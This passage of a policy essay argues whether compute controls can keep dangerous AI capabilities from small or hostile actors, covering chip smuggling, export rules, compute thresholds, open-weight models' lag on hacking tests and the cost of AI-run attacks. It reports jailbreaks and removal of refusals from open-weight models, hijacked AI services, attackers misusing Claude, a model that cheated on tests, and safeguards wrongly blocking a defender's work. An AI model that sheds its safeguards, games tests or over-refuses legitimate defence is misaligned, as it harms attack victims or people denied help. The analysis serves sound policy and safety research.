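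But both figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press investigations to count nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undiscovered cases, is 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all China's compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents.

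Other evidence fits smuggling on this scale. Allen told Congress that journalists interviewed members of eight smuggling networks in 2024, and that each network provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, found 132 advertisements for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that the sellers' figures are probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

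Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. As sales to China fell, data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought more chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese customers could then rent time on them. This seemed legal. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, had advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not an export. The bureau now says that an October 2023 rule already prohibited renting the chips to Chinese companies.

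Nobody knows how much US compute China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million, a range too wide to be much use in estimating Chinese capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million from legal purchases, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud services combined. A colleague of the estimate's author worked backwards from the tasks that Chinese companies run and arrived at 2.8 million, but warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

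### US policy in late 2026

The United States mostly tightened its chip export rules from 2022 until December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on exports at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could let up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make itself that year.

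By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested, according to the Vietnamese news report *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (Báo Quảng Ninh, 2026). An H200 has the same top speed as an H100, so the US government approved more computing power in about five months than smugglers had probably brought into China by the end of 2025. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) reports that Tencent got permission for 150,000 of the chips, although the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025 as a company linked to China's military.

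Approval did not guarantee delivery, and the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. But Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese processors and held up most imports, so about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. A researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) said China had largely refused to accept them. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, but did not explain why.

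Two days later, a new US rule on rented chips took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that will provide a significant amount of compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for a significant amount is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high.

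Such a limit might work well against frontier training but still allow a great deal of smaller-scale training. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations. But if methods have improved threefold a year since 2023, the same chips could reproduce a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about four weeks. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. To enforce that exemption, somebody has to know what the rented chips are doing, which can't be seen from outside the data centre. The rule applies only to companies from particular countries, so a criminal group based anywhere else can rent chips as before.

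US officials have not agreed on whether to limit chip exports further. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was growing to limit chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). A week later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he saw no need for further limits on the older Nvidia chips.

### What denial has achieved

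It is hard to know how China would have done without the controls. Beijing's refusal of the H200s makes it harder, because part of the present shortage is China's own choice. We can at least check the numbers against three possible effects: the controls may have kept China from building frontier-scale models, delayed those models, or left it with less capacity to run them.

A threefold or even tenfold national disadvantage in compute is unlikely by itself to keep a state from training advanced AI. CSIS argues that the national total matters less than the compute a single laboratory can concentrate. The largest American training runs at the time of its analysis used about 100,000 chips, which is 5 per cent of a stock of 2 million H100-equivalents. CSIS believes that China could match such runs, and perhaps go on to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips, by combining slowed-down Nvidia chips,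 smuggled ones and Huawei's. But it does not show that any Chinese laboratory has assembled a cluster of that size, and chips of different makes scattered among rival companies are much less useful than the total suggests.

Restricting chips is more plausible as a way to delay a hostile state than to stop it. A state with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be one to two years behind if the efficiency trends hold. China's overall position is not far from that, since American cloud companies own around 16 million H100-equivalents, six to eight times what China seems to have. But this estimate comes from national totals, and Chinese developers can shorten the delay by learning from other people's models.

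The controls have probably had their clearest effect on the number of chips available. Most AI compute goes to running models, so a company that uses 100,000 chips for training has that many fewer for its customers and experiments. A Chinese laboratory may have enough chips for one very large training run, while its American competitors can do several and still serve hundreds of millions of people. This shortage hampers mass surveillance far more than it does a small team of hackers or weapons scientists.

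The gap may eventually affect training too. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the American company Broadcom shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, as much as China's whole estimated stock at the end of 2025. CSIS expects a single frontier training run to take millions of chips by 2030, and thinks China's patchwork of chips will then no longer be enough. That forecast depends on training runs continuing to grow, but GPT-5's was smaller than its predecessor's.

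All these estimates concern China, which has a chip industry, rich technology companies and a market Nvidia badly wants. The same controls cover Iran and North Korea and probably restrict them much more tightly, though there are no comparable counts. Premise 2 may therefore be close to true for a poor hostile state, even if it is at best half true for China.

### Training spread over many sites

A data centre is easiest to detect when all the chips are in one place. Developers put them together because chips in an ordinary training run exchange results continually, and slow connections would leave the chips idle. A state could spread the work across several sites if each site could train on its own for a while and combine its changes with those of the others later. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this would weaken detection, especially if lower-quality chips could do the work.

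Splitting a training run across sites could make it much less visible. Ten sites with 10,000 H100s each would draw about 13 megawatts apiece, instead of 128 in one place, and many more ordinary industrial buildings draw 13 megawatts than 128. CSIS says China is reportedly already training models across several data centres, but that the approach would need breakthroughs in combining the sites' work. It gives no figures for the size of these runs, so they are weak evidence that anyone can train a frontier model this way.

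Spreading chips across sites does not reduce the number needed, and slow connections probably increase it. The buyer still has to get 100,000 chips from a handful of manufacturers, so controls at the point of sale would remain nearly as effective, while satellite surveillance and power records would become much less useful. For rented chips, the US rule of November 2026 is meant to address the problem by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities that share resources and work as one. But each operator sees only its own customers' orders, so if a company rents moderate amounts from several unrelated operators, none of them may know the total.

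Training on lower-quality chips would be a more serious problem, since US controls exempt gaming chips and other consumer devices. If developers learned to train strong models on large numbers of these, a government could neither find the people doing this nor deny them the hardware. Small actors would gain little secrecy from any of this, because a few dozen rented chips are already almost impossible to detect.

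### Compute thresholds in law

Export controls restrict who can get chips, while some other laws use the amount of training compute to decide which developers have special duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Laws on frontier models in California and New York use 10^26, the same figure as the revoked US executive order of 2023.

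The thresholds are meant to catch models whose dangers nobody knows yet. A regulator cannot test every model for every misuse, but a developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, and others can check the figure afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies the paperwork, because even 10^25 operations cost about $14 million when each chip rents for $2 an hour.

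Good evidence supports Sara Hooker's objection that compute is a poor proxy for risk, and much of it appears in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which defends thresholds. Many changes made after the main training run improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve it more than a twentyfold increase would, yet they take little compute. The EU counts the compute used for fine-tuning, but the amount is too small to change the total much.

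Specialised models are even harder to catch. When researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it proposed tens of thousands in under six hours. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the original AlphaFold was trained with about a thousandth of that.

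Defenders reply that a threshold is only a first filter, and that models that cross it are then tested to see whether they are dangerous. This answers the complaint that many large models are harmless, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do some testing. But it does not address dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody is required to test.

Falling compute requirements widen that gap. Suppose testers find a dangerous capability in a model trained with 10^26 operations. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, somebody can train an equally capable model below the EU's threshold about two years later. If it falls sixfold a year, this takes about fifteen months. The European Commission can change the threshold, but a lower one would soon cover many ordinary models. More than 200 had already passed 10^23 operations when the article appeared. A higher threshold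 would cover fewer models but miss more of those that reach the same capabilities with less compute. Separate tests for particular dangers, such as biological design, would probably be more useful than adjusting one general threshold.

People who plan to misuse a model will not report the training run. The laws affect them only indirectly, through the companies whose models they might use or steal. Against these people, the EU's most valuable rule may be the duty to protect a model from cyberattack, because it makes the weights harder to steal.

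## How actors get capable models without training them

Someone who wants to misuse a model can use one that somebody else has trained. Premise 3, that actors have no such shortcuts, has the most evidence against it of the five premises. An actor who uses a developer's model through a paid or hijacked account needs no chips to run it. An actor who steals or downloads a model's weights needs enough chips to run the model. Only distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, involves a training run, and that run can be much smaller than the one that produced the stronger model.

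### Using a model that someone else runs

With a closed model, the developer has to notice misuse and stop it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign that *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes as the first documented large-scale campaign directed by AI. The attackers used Anthropic's model Claude to split a complicated operation into steps and automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work. They didn't need AI chips of their own, because Claude ran in data centres that Anthropic paid for.

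Anthropic could expose the campaign because the requests went through its own service. For the same reason, in a 2026 case it could detect people using Claude in ways that could help to develop biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Nobody knows how many such users escape notice. A ban also comes after the user has received some answers, so it is a serious setback for spies who need the model every day but a much smaller one for somebody who had only a few questions.

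Other attackers use other people's accounts and servers. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it captured the full instructions of an attack tool that searches for such services. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes how the tool uses the models it finds to plan and direct break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The victim pays for the compute, the attacker stays anonymous, and if the provider bans an account, it is the victim's. The decoy recorded more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests came from people or programs looking for usable models or trying stolen passwords.

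The decoy never carried out the instructions, so these numbers measure how many people are looking for free access, not how many attacks succeed. A hijacker is also limited to the model the victim runs, and to as much use as the victim doesn't notice. The owner can stop him by securing the server, and a commercial provider can stop him if it notices a stolen key in use. Chip controls don't prevent hijacking, because the victim bought or rented the compute legally.

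### Weights outside the developer's control

Only the developer's security can stop a thief from copying a closed model's weights. The best-known case was closer to a leak than a theft. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and within days somebody posted the weights online. That model was well below the frontier. A hostile state is more likely than a criminal group to steal a frontier model, and it would probably keep the weights to itself. Small actors would benefit mainly if somebody published them.

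Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an actor doesn't have to steal them. To examine GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the US government's testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, consists of 753 billion numbers, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If each number takes up one byte, as in the version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI ran, ten H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can just about hold the model. Users who can't get ten chips can pay a company that runs open-weight models for customers.

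Attackers use open systems. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentions that the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. An agent is the software that lets a model take actions on a computer, so the model itself may not have been open-weight.

A developer can delay or refuse a release but cannot undo one, because deleting the files from Hugging Face leaves every downloaded copy in place. It also cannot repair those copies. The security firm Mindgard took a week to get Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer, to drop its restrictions, and told the company. If Moonshot fixes the weakness, only people who choose to download the new version will get the fix. The developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every customer at once, on its own servers.

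Downloaded weights come without filters, monitoring or bans. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but that training works by adjusting the weights, which the user can now change. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal tasks. Many people routinely do this. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models with their refusals removed.

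Often a model has few safeguards to remove. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit, meaning a working way to take advantage of a software flaw, without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology far more often than the American models did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against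 Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the independent tests of GLM-5.2 also found weak safeguards.

### How far open-weight models lag

Premise 3 is therefore false for any capability that an open-weight model already has. For other capabilities, how long the premise can hold depends on the capability lag, which is the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it appears in a model that anybody can download.

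The most careful measurements of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones concern hacking. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published its first public analysis of this gap in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. One of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts per model at each task. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technically minded beginner, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives the exact interval as 4.3 months.

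The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

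Other researchers measure general ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026) used Epoch AI's index in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and matches each new open model to the earliest closed model with the same score. There are two estimates of how far GLM-5.3, released in August, lags in hacking. Barry's estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch AI index of hacking skills. The US government's estimate is reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

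| Measured by | Open-weight models | What the test covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's internal tests | Released January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models | General ability | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Leading models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 3.4 |
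| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, 32-step network | Just under 7 |
| US government, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The figures differ partly because models have uneven skills. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. When Anthropic had models write exploits for flaws in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, succeeded in 56. By that test the lag is four or five months. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen complete attacks to plan and carry out, and it finished three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to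 correct answers*, reports that Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which makes the lag eight months. An index that averages over many hacking skills could easily give a figure between the two.

Familiar test material also distorts the figures. On a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Mythos Preview 90. On an unpublished CAISI test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 42 and 80. Developers cannot train on an unpublished test, so the wider gap is probably more accurate, although the public gap may also be narrower because that test is too easy to separate the two models. In some of Irregular's experiments, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws planted by the testers in open-source programs. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular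 examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so the effect does not obviously favour either open or closed models.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. All of these measurements start when a developer releases or announces the closed model. But Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, so a criminal who could not get into that programme may have had no access to such abilities until an open-weight model had them. In that case, he had to wait the full lag, and only the defenders had those abilities during that time.

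The gap has narrowed since late 2024, but there is no clear trend within 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was close to ten months when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and it has since fallen to between two and three and a half months. AISI's figures also fell between 2025 and the middle of 2026. However, Edwards and Emberson's estimate of four months is slightly more than the three that Epoch AI had found the previous October, and the estimates for GLM-5.3 are no lower than those for GLM-5.2. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 seems to have matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but not at carrying out whole attacks.

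Nearly all of this evidence concerns hacking, and AISI warns against using it to infer lags in other fields. There is much less evidence on biology, but SaferAI puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on its biology tasks too.

### From Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3

Even when the lag is short, the gap in ability can be wide. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the British and American institutes ran before then. The main test, ExploitBench, presents 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* gives the more exact scores, which are 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 76.2 per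 cent for the leading American models. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. The leading American models achieved this on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

In The Last Ones, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, about three months earlier, and succeeded in three of ten attempts according to AISI. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it and gives it initial access. They also point out that the simulated network has no defenders, sets off no alarms and was built with a way through.

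The institutes tested the American models without the outer safeguards that the public versions have, to see the most the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap between 32 and 76 per cent is therefore between an open model and versions of the American models that ordinary customers cannot buy, and an attacker may well get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses his requests. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, though the licence terms are unlikely to deter a criminal.

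In August Z.ai reported that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, more than twice GLM-5.2's score two months before, on a test where Kimi K3 had failed to achieve code execution. Anthropic then counted 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts. These results weaken the suggestion in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* that Kimi K3's failure is a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. Both companies have an interest in impressive numbers, Z.ai because it sells the model and Anthropic because it wants tighter controls on its rivals' releases. But the US government also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. It remains well behind the best closed models at complete attacks. In a similar but not identical set of Irregular's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished nine of ten.

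Z.ai itself thought the model dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model, strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners controlled access. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. It also admitted that once it published the weights, it would have no control over how people changed or used the model.

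The delay is interesting mainly because it was voluntary. A Chinese developer with strong commercial reasons to publish quickly accepted that a model could be too good at hacking to publish at once. But two weeks is short compared with a lag of four to seven months, and users can remove the safeguards added in that time. Finding thousands of flaws is also quicker than repairing them and getting the repairs to users. By October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) had shown that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser before the published fixes reached users. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, offer their most capable hacking models only to organisations that register.

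### The case for open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They conceded that such models carry "real and distinct risks". Their main argument was that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. They also argued that open weights let more people examine a model and find its weaknesses.

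The same month, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards mistook the work for an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead. Taking apart an intruder's program looks much like hacking, and a model that refuses one will often refuse the other. Defenders can also run an open model privately, without sending details of their weaknesses to an outside company. AISI also mentions this advantage, and adds that some safety research is impossible without the weights, that nobody can withdraw an open model its users depend on, and that the open models it tested were much cheaper to run.

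Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied a few days later. He disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and thought the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic would lose customers to free models and Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them. The Hugging Face case can also support a more modest conclusion than the letter's, which is that closed developers could check who their customers are and lift the restrictions for genuine defenders. Their registration schemes are meant to do roughly this. It would help a company the size of Hugging Face more than a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program.

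The two sides disagree about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Both accept that publishing a model also gives it to attackers, so neither position supports premise 3. A ban would be hard to make effective because the strongest open-weight models in these tests came from Chinese companies. An American law could stop American firms from hosting these models, but it could not recall existing copies.

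### Somebody still has to train the model

Every route in this section starts with a model that somebody paid to train, and for an open-weight model that cost can be surprisingly low. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5, released the previous August, is 6.6 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, so Moonshot came close to OpenAI's result less than six months later with about a tenth of the compute. At $2 an hour for an H100, training Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $8 million.

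Part of the saving may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This takes a large number of answers, so the stronger model's developer has the best chance of stopping it by looking for customers who collect them in bulk. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly from the output of Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. According to The Decoder, distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is so much better at general tasks than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so Claude's answers would contain little advanced material on attacks for another model to learn from.

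That is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. If The Decoder is right, a closed model's safeguards protect against copying as well as direct misuse. That protection is limited, because Z.ai achieved GLM-5.3's large improvement only by training GLM-5.2 further on its own practice tasks, without a new base model and, as far as we know, without answers that a closed model is meant to withhold. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and try the same, but few small groups could build the practice environments. Z.ai itself could produce enough of them only by having AI agents build some.

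Small actors depend on what a few well-funded companies decide to publish, so limiting those companies' compute indirectly limits everyone who downloads their models. That limit is loose at present, since a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's needs about 5,600 H100s for a month, less than 0.3 per cent of the chips that China probably had at the end of 2025. Such a run is also below the 10^25 operations at which European law presumes a systemic risk. If the leading open models grow much larger, as the closed ones have, chip controls could delay them more.

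The companies' own plans may matter sooner. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists the larger Qwen3-Max as available only through the company's service. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek also withheld the weights of their best new models, everyone would still have the models already published. A small group that wanted anything better would have to get past a developer's checks, hijack someone else's access, or wait until it could afford to train the model itself.

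## How much compute it takes to use a model for harm

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but they still need chips to run it. Premise 4 is that using a model for grave harm takes more compute than small and hostile actors can get. This is false for carrying out a single network attack or answering a few hard questions, where the compute costs between a few dollars and a few thousand. The premise is much more plausible for harms that need a very large number of copies of a model running at once.

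### What a model needs in order to run

A chip works quickly only with weights that are in its own memory, so the first requirement is enough memory to hold them. The memory needed is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) times the bytes each one takes up. Developers commonly use one or two bytes per parameter, but users can round them to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality.

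Stored at 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes. That fits on one gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes, and leaves some room for the text the model is working on. Someone without such a card can rent one. The median price in November 2026 was $0.48 an hour, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). At that price, a month of continuous use costs about $350.

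A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the model. At Sarı's median of $3.92 per chip per hour, the server costs $31 an hour to rent, or about $22,600 for 30 days. But IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100s at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour, which would put the same server between $11 and $98 an hour. Finding one may take time, since Sarı could confirm availability for only 30 per cent of H100 listings.

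The other requirement is arithmetic, roughly two operations per token for each parameter the model uses. The largest models usually use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion parameters per token, each token takes about 10^11 operations and 100 million tokens take about 10^19. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Kimi K2.5 took 580,000 times that much compute.

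### What one attempt at an attack costs

AISI allows at most 100 million tokens for a single attempt at The Last Ones, its simulated company network, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full attempt would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both Chinese open-weight models. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

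DeepSeek's tokens are so cheap partly because the model accomplishes less with them. V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even when it came out. AISI therefore also compared costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. So for work that V4-Pro can do reliably, an attacker would pay about 1/45 as much as with Opus 4.5.

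These prices are for tokens bought from a company that serves many customers on the same chips. Someone who wants privacy and rents a whole eight-chip server spends $46 in about an hour and a half, whether or not the server is busy. Private use is therefore expensive for a single attempt and makes more sense for a group that can keep the server busy all day. A criminal group can afford either option, and so can many individuals.

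### What a larger token budget buys

Supporters of premise 4 might reply that a model needs far more tokens to do anything really dangerous. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests. Extra tokens had rarely changed results for older models, which lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from mistakes. The newest models in the study, from November 2025, kept doing better as the budget grew. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

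Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 60 per cent would take almost 50 times as many tokens, or about 2.4 billion per attempt. At $10 to $60 per 50 million tokens, each attempt would cost roughly $500 to $3,000. The cost rises steeply, but from such a low starting point that it remains small compared with the damage a serious intrusion can do.

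Longer jobs also take more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. At Opus's price in that test, a billion tokens costs $850, so a week's work might cost a few thousand dollars, which is probably less than a security expert would charge.

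Newer models also gain more from a large token budget. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured by how long it would take a human, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for frontier models. Testing a model on a small budget can therefore greatly understate how dangerous it would be if someone spent another $50 on running it.

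Extra tokens sometimes don't improve a model's results. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than usual on tests in several fields. On a set of difficult medical conversations, all six models had practically stopped improving by 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early although it had 100 million tokens available. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying an exploit. A model that gives advice on laboratory work usually cannot check it this way, so someone planning a biological attack might gain little from more tokens. This does not support premise 4, because the attacker needs few tokens if the model knows the answers, and more compute would not help if it doesn't.

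### When another attempt helps

An attacker can also spend money on repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Kimi K3 succeeded one time in ten on The Last Ones. At that rate, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 22 fail is 0.9^22, or just under 10 per cent. Twenty-two attempts cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price and $1,900 at Opus's. Better models need fewer attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the same network in three attempts out of ten, and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six. At those rates, seven attempts with GPT-5.5 or three with Mythos Preview would give an attacker a chance of over 90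 per cent.

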